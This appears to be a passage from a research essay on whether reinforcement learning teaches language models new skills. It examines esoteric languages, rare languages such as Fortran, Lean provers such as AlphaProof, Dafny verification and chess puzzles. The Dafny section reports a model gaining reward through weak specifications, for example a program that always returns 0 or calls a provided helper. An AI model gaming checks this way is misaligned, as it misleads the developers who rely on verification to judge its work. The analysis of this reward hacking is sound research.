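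Training on one subject sometimes improves performance in another, which further complicates the comparison. Extra mathematics increased Qwen's gains in science, but when Bansal and colleagues trained their small model on mathematics, its scores on six non-mathematical benchmarks stayed about the same. A direct test would pretrain two models on the same corpus, adding worked solutions in one subject for the first model and an equal amount in an unrelated subject for the second. Both models would then train on questions with answer keys in each subject. Comparing their gains would show how much the gain in each subject depends on text from that subject.

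## Programming languages with large and small bodies of code

Programming offers something close to a natural experiment. A programmer can write the same algorithm in any general-purpose language, and the same tests can check every version because they use only the program's input and output. Solutions are therefore equally easy to check in every language, while the amount of human-written code varies by a factor of hundreds or thousands. If gains depend on worked solutions in the language itself, a model should improve a lot in Python and very little in Fortran.

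Languages also differ in how hard they are to write and in how closely they resemble better-known ones, so the amount of code is never the only difference between them.

### Eighty problems in five esoteric languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) took the comparison to an extreme in *EsoLang-Bench*. They wrote 80 short problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs lie on a grid, and execution can run across it in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions. Shakespeare programs are plays in which the characters' compliments and insults set the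 values of numbers. All five languages can in principle compute anything that Python can.

This Python program reads two digits, such as 23, and prints their sum, 5:

```
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

The same program in Brainfuck is:

```
,>,[<+>-]++++++[<-------->-]<.
```

The program reads the two characters into neighbouring cells, counts the second cell down to zero while counting the first one up, and then subtracts 48, because computers store the character for the digit *d* as the number 48 + *d*. It works only for sums below ten. The benchmark's own addition problem includes negative and three-digit numbers, which take far more code to handle.

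Sharma and Chopra tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (at its highest reasoning setting) and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Each model received the language's documentation, and its program had to pass six tests. They tried five ways of prompting, three of which ran the program, reported the results and allowed up to five rounds of revision. As a measure of how much code people have written, they took the number of GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name:

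| Language | Tagged repositories | Best score of any model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 |

The gap between Python and the other languages is very large, but among the five esoteric languages, scores barely correlate with repository counts (rank correlation 0.1). Brainfuck has 24 times as many repositories as Befunge-98 but a lower score, though these scores represent only five and nine solved problems, respectively.

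All the solved problems came from the easiest quarter of the set. Sharma and Chopra drew eight attempts per problem, and the other 60 problems remained unsolved in every language. Eight failures on one problem are weak evidence, but 480 failures across all 60 suggest that a model's average success rate on them is below about 0.6%.

### What a repository count measures

Repository counts are a rough proxy for worked solutions. GitHub's topic pages list only projects whose owners tagged them, and a project tagged "brainfuck" may be an interpreter written in C that contains hardly any Brainfuck. An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* claimed that esoteric languages have 1,000 to 100,000 times less training data than Python, but the later version claims only that they have 340 to 60,000 times fewer repositories.

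Different proxies can reverse the order of the major languages. By topic tags, Python has slightly more repositories than JavaScript, which has 648,084. But *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports that JavaScript makes up 17.0% of The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code, and Python only 3.6%. Such counts can separate Python from Brainfuck but can't reliably rank Whitespace against Befunge-98.

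### Scarce, or hard by design?

One objection is that esoteric languages are difficult on purpose. Brainfuck's inventor wanted the smallest possible compiler and had no interest in making programs easy to write, so a model might do badly in Brainfuck even after reading as much of it as it has of Python. Sharma and Chopra partly agree, since they name the exotic syntax as a second and more important reason the benchmark is hard.

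In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't push leading models down to single-digit scores. They point to medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, new mathematical discoveries, high scores in Rust, which has less public code than Python, and a test in which accuracy falls gradually as functions become more deeply nested. Most of this answers a different objection, that the problems themselves are too hard, which the perfect Python scores already rule out. The Rust result is more relevant, but Rust's designers intended it for practical use. They concede that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as an invented language whose complexity stays the same while the amount of training text varies.

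They also link the types of error to the scarcity of code. GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 usually ran, and their most common fault was wrong output, while 70% to 100% of its programs in the other three languages failed before they started. They infer that a little exposure teaches a model the syntax, and that the scarcest languages don't provide even that. But Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace, one of the other three, so the repository counts don't support this division. The EsoLang-Bench project page also gives a different breakdown, in which 93% of Befunge-98 errors and 59% of Shakespeare errors occurred while the program was running.

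The zero score for Whitespace needs particular caution. Models tended to surround their programs with visible text, such as an English introduction, and the benchmark's interpreter rejected any program containing it, although Sharma and Chopra describe the language as ignoring visible characters. These programs might have failed even if the interpreter had ignored the text, because it would have read the spaces between the English words as commands. One prompting method showed the models three solved Whitespace problems that, according to the paper's appendix, came from the benchmark itself. A model could have scored 3.8% by copying those solutions, but none did. This suggests that the models had trouble producing Whitespace output as well as programming in it.

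### Agents that generate the code

Tool use soon overtook these scores. The project page from March 2026 gives 13.8% in Brainfuck as the best result for an agent, a model that can run programs and edit files. Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to six agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could test programs locally as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem, and learned only how many hidden tests each answer passed. Two of the models had also taken part in the original study:

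| Language | GPT-5.4, best without tools (%) | GPT-5.4 as an agent (%) | Kimi K2.5, best without tools (%) | Kimi K2.5 as an agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31.3 |

GPT-5.4's pretraining text presumably did not change between the two studies, so a shortage of Brainfuck programs there can't have made the problems unsolvable for the model. Kimi had solved 98.8% of the same problems in Python but still did poorly as an agent in three of the four languages, so skill at the problems themselves was not enough.

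The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming. In Python, an agent can name each memory cell and write a reusable function that prints the symbols for adding two numbers, so it doesn't have to track the pointer's position through thousands of characters. On the addition problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test.

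When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. JavaScript generators worked nearly as well as Python ones. Rust generators did too for GPT-5.4, but Opus solved only 55 problems with them. The benefit came from having some familiar language to work in. Even without generators, the agents did far better than the 6.2% in the original study. Models in that study also received interpreter feedback, but for only five rounds.

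Weaker agents gained almost nothing from a written description of the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. Given a small library of working Python functions for building generators, which contained no solutions to the problems, Sonnet solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. This resembles the difference between text about a subject and worked solutions, except that the agents could run the library directly instead of learning from it.

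Strong agents thus used their ability in a well-documented language to get results in one with little code. Counting worked solutions separately for each language doesn't capture this transfer. But these scores are for finished models, so we can't tell from them how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### Gains in five working languages

*Agnostics* measures that contribution directly. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO, separately in Lua, R, Julia, Fortran and OCaml. People use all five languages for real work, so the "hard by design" objection is much weaker here. In training, the models made 32 attempts at each of 5,369 competition problems, and an attempt received a reward of 1 only if its program produced the right output in every test. Setting up a new language required little more than the commands for installing and running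 it.

They tested the models on 499 other competition problems, adapted from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the share of problems solved at one attempt, along with each language's share of The Stack v2:

| Language | Share of The Stack v2 (%) | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after | Gain, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 0.53 | 11 | 23 | 11 | 25 | 14 |
| R | 0.35 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 19 | 10 |
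| Julia | 0.10 | 10 | 22 | 9 | 25 | 16 |
| Fortran | 0.07 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| OCaml | not listed | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Fortran has the smallest listed share of code and made the largest gain at both sizes. Julia has less than a third as much code as R but ended well ahead of it. Four languages are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the prediction that less code means a smaller gain. The starting scores fit better with the idea that scarce code lowers performance, at least for Fortran.

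Fortran is also an unusually clear example of training from rare successes. To help the model start, the researchers added advice on Fortran to the prompt, written by another model after it had looked at typical mistakes. Even so, only 0.09% of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's programs passed, or 158 programs in a sample as large as the one used in training. During training, 6.64% passed, about 11,400. The researchers left the advice out of the final test, so the trained model had learned to manage without it.

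The toy model would predict a gain of less than three points from 32 attempts at this success rate, but the actual gain was 15 points, on problems the language model had never practised. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' threshold of successes fits better. At the initial success rate of 0.09%, up to about 156 of the 5,369 groups would contain a correct program, roughly twice the number that was nearly always enough in their puzzle games. The comparison is loose, but it suggests why such a low rate could be enough. The syntax for declaring a variable or reading a line of input is the same in every program, so one success can help with thousands of other problems.

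### What the training repaired

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 classify the faults in five OCaml programs for each of 100 test problems. After training, the share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because these errors are easier to notice when a program is otherwise correct. The pattern was the same in the other four languages.

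Part of the improvement may come from handling input and output better. R has several ways to read input, but only one works everywhere, and a model that uses the wrong one fails every problem. The 8-billion-parameter models gained only 5 points in Lua and 8 in Julia and R on MultiPL-E, an easier benchmark that avoids this difficulty by asking for single functions. They also started much higher there, between 44% and 63%, so they had less room to improve.

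Neither Qwen3 model was strictly a base model, because Alibaba had already given both extensive further training. Three models from other families improved less. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, which had no previous reinforcement learning, gained between 1 and 4 points on the competition problems in Lua, Julia and R, and Phi-4-mini gained nothing in Julia. The size of the Qwen gains may therefore be partly due to the Qwen models themselves.

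The researchers also fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,987 Fortran solutions written by Sonnet 4. It scored only 3%, compared with 15% after reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that checking works better than written solutions, because Sonnet scored only 12% on the test and the researchers apparently kept its wrong answers in the training set, whereas a fair comparison would use only solutions that work.

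Training more on the same human-written code may not help much either. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which repeating code in scarce languages more often during pretraining improved results only slightly, and further training on existing code in those languages had a negligible effect.

### Worked solutions made with a compiler

If a model writes too many syntax errors to earn any reward, a developer can first teach it the syntax with machine-generated and machine-checked solutions. Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Selective Left-Shift*. For each problem, the model wrote a program, saw the compiler's error message or one failed test, and tried again. The researchers kept only programs that passed every test and fine-tuned the model on them. They then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty, with partial credit for programs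 that compiled or passed some of the tests. They discarded any group of attempts in which none earned full marks, so that training wouldn't reinforce mediocre programs.

In Julia, the whole procedure, including fine-tuning, raised accuracy by 24.6 points on MultiPL-E and 30.2 points on the harder problems from *Agnostics*. The second gain is nearly twice that from reinforcement learning alone. Samaraweera and colleagues report that the procedure cost about a sixth as much as reinforcement learning alone, and that fine-tuning by itself roughly matched the previous best results, so reinforcement learning apparently added about half of the improvement on the harder problems.

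They also tried Ballerina, a language their employer, WSO2, develops for connecting network services. They say it is almost absent from pretraining text. Accuracy rose by 45.3 points on MultiPL-E, to 49.7%, and by 22.1 points on the harder problems, though the training set had no human-written Ballerina examples. By comparison, CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems, has 10,800 programs in Julia and 3.2 million in Python. Ballerina gained more than Julia on MultiPL-E, the easier test, and less on the harder problems. But Ballerina started at about 4% on MultiPL-E, which left far more room for improvement, so these figures don't isolate the effect of scarcity.

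The most specialised case is Form, a language used in particle physics to manipulate algebraic expressions that can run to billions of terms. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) found that large models, including one with 756 billion parameters, could not write a working program for any of 100 open-ended tasks without documentation. He assembled 4,633 training examples and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them, without reinforcement learning, in about 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

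About half of the examples came from DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a model with 304 billion parameters, which wrote roughly 10,000 candidate programs. Chargeishvili ran each one in Form, discarded those that failed or printed something trivial, and had a second model check that the rest followed their instructions. After he removed duplicates, 2,465 remained. The other examples were open-ended programs, 43 programs from a tutorial, and 1,075 questions and answers about the language. A model had checked the questions and answers, but they could not be tested by running them.

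The small model then produced exactly the right output on 97.7% of 664 fully specified tasks. Of the 100 open-ended programs, 83 ran, but a program can run and still be wrong. Eighty-nine of the open-ended tasks had a definite output, and the small model matched it on 16 of them. The larger models had part of a syntax guide in their prompts, and the best of them matched it on 5. Many of the instructions were vague, so a program that failed to match wasn't necessarily wrong. On two smaller and harder sets, Chargeishvili found no statistically significant difference between the small model and the larger ones.

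Every model had one attempt and could not run its program. The large models might do much better if they could run Form, given how much tools changed the results in Brainfuck. Still, the experiment shows that a small model can outperform the larger one that generated much of its training material. The filter made this possible, since the student was trained mostly on programs that worked, while the teacher kept producing many that didn't. As in chess, a reliable checker and repeated attempts produced worked solutions that people had not written.

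### What scarcity limits

A shortage of code lowers a model's initial performance. The same Qwen model that solved 11% of competition problems in Lua solved almost none in Fortran, and the models in the Form study could do nothing on the open-ended tasks without documentation. There is little sign that scarcity also limits improvement. Performance improved more in Fortran than in Lua with the same problems and amount of training, and it improved a great deal in Ballerina without human examples, though partly through fine-tuning.

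Much of the models' difficulty came from not knowing syntax and built-in functions, which compiler feedback can help them learn. But even with an interpreter and unlimited test runs, GPT-5.4 failed 51 of 80 Brainfuck problems when it had to write the code by hand, because it had trouble keeping track of memory. That difficulty has more to do with the language's design than with how many programs people have written in it.

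These results count against the premise that coverage stays within its own domain, at least if each programming language is a domain. They are weaker evidence against the sharpening view as a whole. A defender can say that a model learns algorithms from solutions in Python and C++, and that training in Fortran only teaches it to express them. On that account, a rare language is not really a domain with few relevant worked solutions. This fits another result from *Agnostics*, in which the same competition problems did not improve Qwen3-1.7B or Llama-3.2-3B, perhaps because they were too hard for models of that size. Easy checking did not help there. A compiler can detect errors in a model's Fortran, but the model still has to find an algorithm that solves the problem.

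## Formal proofs and verified programs

A proof assistant accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. This is about the strictest check there is, whereas tests of a Fortran program can only show that it gives the right output on some inputs. Few people write proofs in the form a proof assistant needs, so there are few human worked solutions. The sharpening argument therefore predicts small gains in formal proof, and the checking explanation predicts large ones.

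### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *a* = *b* + *c*. Then *a* = *c* + *b*, because the order of addition makes no difference. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, this theorem and its proof take two lines:

```
theorem swap_sum (a b c : Nat) (h : a = b + c) : a = c + b := by
  rw [h, Nat.add_comm]
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces the three numbers, labels the assumption *h* and states the conclusion. The second line is the proof. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", uses *h* to replace *a* with *b* + *c*, which leaves *b* + *c* = *c* + *b* to prove. It then applies `Nat.add_comm`, the library's theorem that the order of two numbers doesn't change their sum. Lean turns commands like `rw`, called tactics, into a full logical derivation, and its central program, the kernel, checks that derivation.

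Lean's proof check is much stricter than comparing final answers. Lean would have rejected the base model's lucky solution to the diamond-ring problem at the first wrong sum. A proof also has no final answer to guess, so a model rarely succeeds in Lean by luck.

### How much formal mathematics people have written

Most human-written Lean is in a shared library called mathlib. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions by 770 contributors, including many entries that were generated automatically. The library had 2.18 million lines in February 2026, according to *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations* (2026). *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) measured 2.36 million lines in a later version.

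*MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes 263.9 billion tokens of ordinary mathematical writing from 106.5 million English web documents. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) is a separate collection of 133 billion tokens from the same web archive. The table compares these with mathlib at an assumed average of 20 tokens per line of Lean. If the true average were 40, the ratios would halve.

| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Size relative to mathlib |
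|---|---|---|
| mathlib | about 0.05 | 1 |
| MegaMath question-and-answer pairs | 7.0 | about 150 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 133 | about 2,800 |
| MegaMath web text | 263.9 | about 5,600 |

The question-and-answer pairs come closest to a count of worked solutions. Zhou and colleagues used language models to extract them from web pages and to add or improve the intermediate steps. They collected 22.6 million pairs, about 80 for every theorem in mathlib. That count probably overstates what people wrote, since models supplied some of the steps and the same pair may appear in two versions, but it also leaves out proofs in papers and textbooks that aren't in question-and-answer form. Informal worked solutions may therefore outnumber formal ones by a factor closer to a hundred than to several thousand.

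### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof became a strong prover from this small formal record. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe what it learned from:

| Stage | Material | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | General text and code |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 300,000 single proof steps | Human proofs in mathlib |
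| Problems for reinforcement learning | About 80 million Lean statements | A language model's translations of about 1 million problems in ordinary language |
| Proofs during reinforcement learning | Proofs and disproofs of those statements | AlphaProof itself |

The translation step, called autoformalisation, covers only the problem statements, so AlphaProof had to find the proofs. Its network of 3 billion parameters takes what remains to be proved as input, suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest will be. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and follows the promising branches. Each tactic carries a one-point penalty, which favours short proofs. The network then learns from the attempts Lean checked.

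By the end of training, AlphaProof had settled all but a fraction of the 80 million statements, so it had presumably produced tens of millions of proofs and disproofs. Its training memory could hold 60 million of its own steps, 200 times the number of human steps. Human steps still made up about a tenth of the training data during reinforcement learning.

Mistranslations did little harm because a problem whose meaning the translator has changed is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can still check the attempt. In ordinary RLVR, by contrast, the model is rewarded for wrong answers when the answer key is wrong.

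AlphaProof's success rate on three sets of unseen competition problems rose throughout reinforcement learning, starting from the level of the fine-tuned model. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the final version solved about 30% with only 300 search steps per problem. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search, at least within the amounts of search they tried. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the less-trained model caught up when it had enough attempts. Tree search differs from independent sampling, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but AlphaProof's result is hard to explain as sharpening alone.

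AlphaProof can also train on a single hard problem by generating variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and training on those before returning to the original. Compared with 12 hours of search on one of Google's TPU processors, this raised the success rate by 15 percentage points on both the IMO set and a set from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. But the extra training used up to hundreds of processor-days per problem, so a defender of sharpening can reasonably ask whether a search using as much compute would have found the same proofs.

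At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, after several days of computation. Combined with a separate geometry system, it achieved a silver-medal score.

### Other provers

Several other provers learn from proofs they found themselves. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) surveys this work. One early system, HyperTree Proof Search, raised its score in the proof language Metamath from 65.4% to 82.6% by updating itself with each new proof. DeepSeek-Prover began with synthetic Lean proofs. Version 1.5 added reinforcement learning based on whether proofs passed Lean's checker, and version 2 put more emphasis on splitting a theorem into smaller goals. Goedel-Prover started from the human proofs in mathlib and then went through a similar cycle of self-improvement.

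The best systems have since come to solve nearly all the problems in the competition tests. Seed-Prover 1.5 solves almost 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of competition and graduate-level problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that it solved 11 of 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. These scores are for finished systems, some of which call tools or combine several components, so they don't isolate the gain from reinforcement learning. Still, formal provers have evidently become strong despite a shortage of human formal proofs.

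### Dafny programs that met weak specifications

Training models to prove programs correct has been harder. In Dafny, a language for verified programs, a programmer writes code and specifies what it must do. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every permitted input. Tan estimates that there is orders of magnitude less verified code than formal mathematics.

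One researcher trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 618 programming problems in Dafny. A program earned 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise. The average reward on 265 unseen problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, which implies that between 53% and 58% of the programs passed verification at the peak.

Many of those programs may not have solved the intended problem. Tan examined the outputs for five test problems that his software had logged throughout training. In one, about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be zero or more, so a program that always returned 0 passed. In another, about the area of a farm, the prompt included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model could call it. Five problems are too few to estimate how common such shortcuts were, but a model could get a high score by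 using them instead of the intended algorithm.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark for difficulty, faithfulness to the problem in ordinary words, and how much of the solution they gave away. He kept 1,149 tasks and trained the 7-billion-parameter model again. In a later run, he switched to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which could see the solver's complaints and try up to four times:

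| Run | Before training | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original tasks, average reward (%) | 2.2 | 58.1 | 53.9 |
| 7B, filtered tasks, average reward (%) | 0.3 | 24.7 | 9.7 |
| 30B, filtered tasks, solved within four attempts (%) | 5.4 | 32.5 | 31.1 |

The final 9.7% in the second run is an average reward, not a pass rate, and a model whose programs nearly all compiled but never passed verification could earn the same average. At the peak, however, at least 16% of programs must have passed, so the model learned something before it got worse. Its reward on the training tasks also fell, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause of the decline.

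Weak specifications explain only part of the drop between the first two runs. The filtered set also drew on more sources, and the model had to return its code in a stricter format. Tan points to a lack of signal too, since harder tasks produce more groups in which every attempt fails. He warns that the third run isn't a clean comparison, as the model, the reward and the number of attempts all changed. The solver's feedback may have mattered less than it seems, because 87 of 90 logged successes on test problems came on the first attempt.

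The Dafny runs show that reliable checking isn't enough for a large gain in the skill a developer wants. Dafny's solver worked correctly, but some specifications were too weak. The Dafny model had to write the program as well as the proof, so it could be rewarded for a useless program that met a weak specification. AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated theorem, because the skill it needed was proving whatever statement it was given.

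The poor final score should not be attributed to the shortage of human solutions, because Tan trained a fairly small model on only 919 filtered tasks, whereas AlphaProof had 80 million statements and about 80,000 processor-days of training. Existing models also do better in Dafny than the scarcity of human solutions would suggest. In a benchmark that Tan cites, language models without special training solved 82% of the Dafny tasks but only 27% of the Lean ones. Dafny's solver fills in much of the proof automatically, while in Lean the model has to write more of it. Tan's own experiment also found that some of the Dafny specifications are weak.

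### Could informal proofs supply the ideas?

A defender of sharpening could reply to AlphaProof that although formal proofs are scarce, people have written an enormous number of informal ones, and a model can learn the ideas from those. It would then need formal examples only to learn the notation, and a few hundred thousand may be enough. The same defence applies to Fortran, since a model can learn the algorithms from Python.

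Some evidence suggests that training on informal mathematics helps models write formal proofs. Hubert and colleagues call pretraining on code and mathematical text an essential foundation for learning from much smaller formal datasets. Tan's survey reports results for Llemma, a pair of models with extra pretraining on mathematics. Without any fine-tuning on proofs, the smaller model's score on formal competition problems rose from 20.5% to 26.2%, and the larger one's from 22.2% to 25.8%. These gains are modest, and the extra text included some formal proofs, so we can't tell how much the informal text contributed. Tan also describes work on Coq, another proof assistant, in which language models often got the broad structure of a proof right but failed on the details, as one would expect if they had the ideas but not the notation.

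AI systems now also translate long human proofs into formal ones. Math, Inc.'s Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the solutions to two sphere-packing problems, which concern how densely equal balls can fill a space. It built on a detailed human plan for 8 dimensions and worked from the original paper for 24. Most of the notable AI formalisations that Rothgang lists, such as that of the Green–Tao theorem on prime numbers, also cover results with published proofs. In these cases, the ideas came from human worked solutions.

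Formalising a proof takes more than a change of notation. When mathematicians formalised a recent theorem in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a team of experts spent a month just translating the statement of the key intermediate result. On VERINA, a set of verified-programming tasks in Lean, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but completed the proof of correctness for only 4.9%. The sharpening view can also explain this gap, since people publish a lot of code but seldom write out why it is correct, even informally.

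Problems without a known human solution are harder for the defence to explain. Harmonic's Aristotle, a prover that includes an informal reasoning component, found and verified proofs for Erdős problems that had been open for decades, so it had no written solution to translate. It could still have combined methods from solutions to other problems. A defender can count that as coverage, but then coverage no longer means that the model has read solutions to problems of the same kind.

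Scores by topic could test the defence more directly. If informal proofs supply the ideas, provers should improve most in the branches of mathematics with the most informal solutions, even when the branches have equal amounts of Lean code. Tan cites a study in which provers did much worse on research-level theorems than on competition problems. This fits the defence, because the web has far more solutions to competition problems, but research theorems are also harder and depend on more specialised definitions. Hubert and colleagues break down AlphaProof's results by subject, but a test would also need counts of formal and informal text in each subject.

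Another test would give the same prover a correct outline in ordinary language, an irrelevant outline of the same length, or no outline, keeping everything else the same. If the correct outline helped a lot, that would show that the prover had more trouble finding the ideas for a proof than writing them in Lean. If it made little difference, the prover either could already find the ideas or couldn't turn them into Lean. Removing informal mathematics from the pretraining text would then help distinguish these two explanations. Systems like Aristotle succeed with informal reasoning, but their scores don't isolate the effect of the plan because they also depend on the search and the prover.

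Like the defence for Fortran, this one saves sharpening only by giving up the premise that coverage stays within its own domain.

### Human proofs and machine-written proofs

Human proofs are now a minority of the available Lean code. Asher and Pellegrino measured four libraries that AI systems wrote with little human review. These libraries total about 10.9 million lines, more than four times as many as mathlib, and the largest, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million. Mathlib may also include some AI drafts, since Asher and Pellegrino call a library human-written if people review every contribution.

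The machine-written proofs contain between 0.81 and 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the three human-written libraries, where people more often turn such claims into separate, reusable theorems. The purpose of the proof explains part of this difference. Mathlib's community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which contain 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, within the range of the AI libraries.

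*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found a similar difference in 96 projects from OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics. In 40% of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate claims made the proof longer than it would have been without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. OpenAI's proofs also achieved only 31% of the saving possible from proving a repeated piece once and reusing it, compared with 73% for mathlib's. A model that only reproduced the most likely human proofs would presumably write proofs more like mathlib's. However, a proof can have an unusual style and still rest on a familiar idea, so these measurements are weak evidence about whether the mathematics is new.

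Machine-written proofs have evidently replaced most human proofs in training provers. AlphaProof needed some human steps to learn Lean, but then produced far more proof steps than people had given it. This adds to the evidence that model-written text can replace human text as a source of coverage, at least where a program can check every step. People still supplied the million original problems and much of the mathematics in the network's pretraining data. Lean can check whether a machine-written proof is correct, but not whether it is a good example to learn from. Training one prover on mathlib and another on an equal amount of Tau Ceti would show how much the difference matters.

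## Puzzles, games and search tasks with few written solutions

People have seldom written out solutions to generated puzzles or unfamiliar games in any notation. Defenders of the sharpening explanation therefore have less written work to point to here than in formal proof, where they can cite the large body of informal mathematics. Developers can still train models on these tasks because a program can usually check the outcome, so the sharpening and checking explanations again predict opposite results.

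### Two thousand steps of training

Wu and colleagues found that the small model ProRL lost more answers than it gained. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia built it from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps, when a few hundred was common. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. The team penalised the model for drifting from a reference model, and periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, to keep it from settling too early on one approach.

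Accuracy on a single attempt rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in code, 25 on difficult science questions and 55 on the logic puzzles. The logic puzzles started lowest, at about 4%, so some of their gain may come from learning how to format the answers. Logic puzzles also gained more than mathematics or code in Guru.

The team's main claim is that pass@k at large k rose little or even fell on tasks where the starting model was already strong, many of them in mathematics. Where it was weak, pass@k often rose at every number of attempts they tried, including on some puzzles that the starting model never solved. The Zebra puzzle in Guru showed a similar gain, with pass@k curves that didn't cross before and after training.

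Liu and colleagues then asked whether familiarity could explain the difference. They used a "creativity index", which measures how much of a model's output can be pieced together from passages in existing text, in this case the open pretraining corpus Dolma. Training tended to raise pass@k least on tasks where the starting model's answers overlapped most with Dolma.

The results on familiar tasks fit the sharpening argument, which predicts large gains there only when the model gets a single attempt. The unfamiliar tasks are a problem for the argument, because the model improved on them despite having little to sharpen. The overlap measure is also only a rough guide to how many solutions were in a model's training data, because the starting model was not trained on Dolma and two solutions can share stock phrases but use different methods.

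The strongest criticism comes from Wu and colleagues, who allowed thousands of attempts per problem, whereas Liu and colleagues allowed up to 256. Some of the expansion Liu and colleagues found at 256 attempts may therefore be rare solutions becoming common. Long training on puzzles seems to have made many rare solutions usable and added a few new ones.

### A plateau in chess

Results on chess puzzles were less encouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained general Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to find the best move in Lichess puzzles. The prompt gave the position in standard notation and listed the legal moves, and the model could reason at length before choosing one.

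The researchers compared two rewards in GRPO. In the sparse version, the model earned 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other. In the dense version, a separate chess network scored the chosen move by the probability of winning after it, so a decent wrong move earned more than a blunder. That network has only 270 million parameters, but it solves 95.4% of Lichess puzzles after training on 15 billion positions and moves rated by the chess engine Stockfish.

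Training with the sparse reward failed completely for two of the three models. The dense reward generally worked better than both the sparse reward and supervised fine-tuning on the best moves. It plausibly helps because a group of wrong moves can still contain better and worse ones, so fewer groups are silent. Even so, every model levelled off at 25% to 30%, while a chess model rated 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player, solves 66.5%.

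Hwang and colleagues tested whether the models lacked good examples of reasoning by fine-tuning two of them on a thousand reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning. The models wrote fuller analyses but plateaued at similar levels, and Llama finished worse than it had without the traces. A thousand traces is a small number, though, and traces from a stronger chess player might have helped more.

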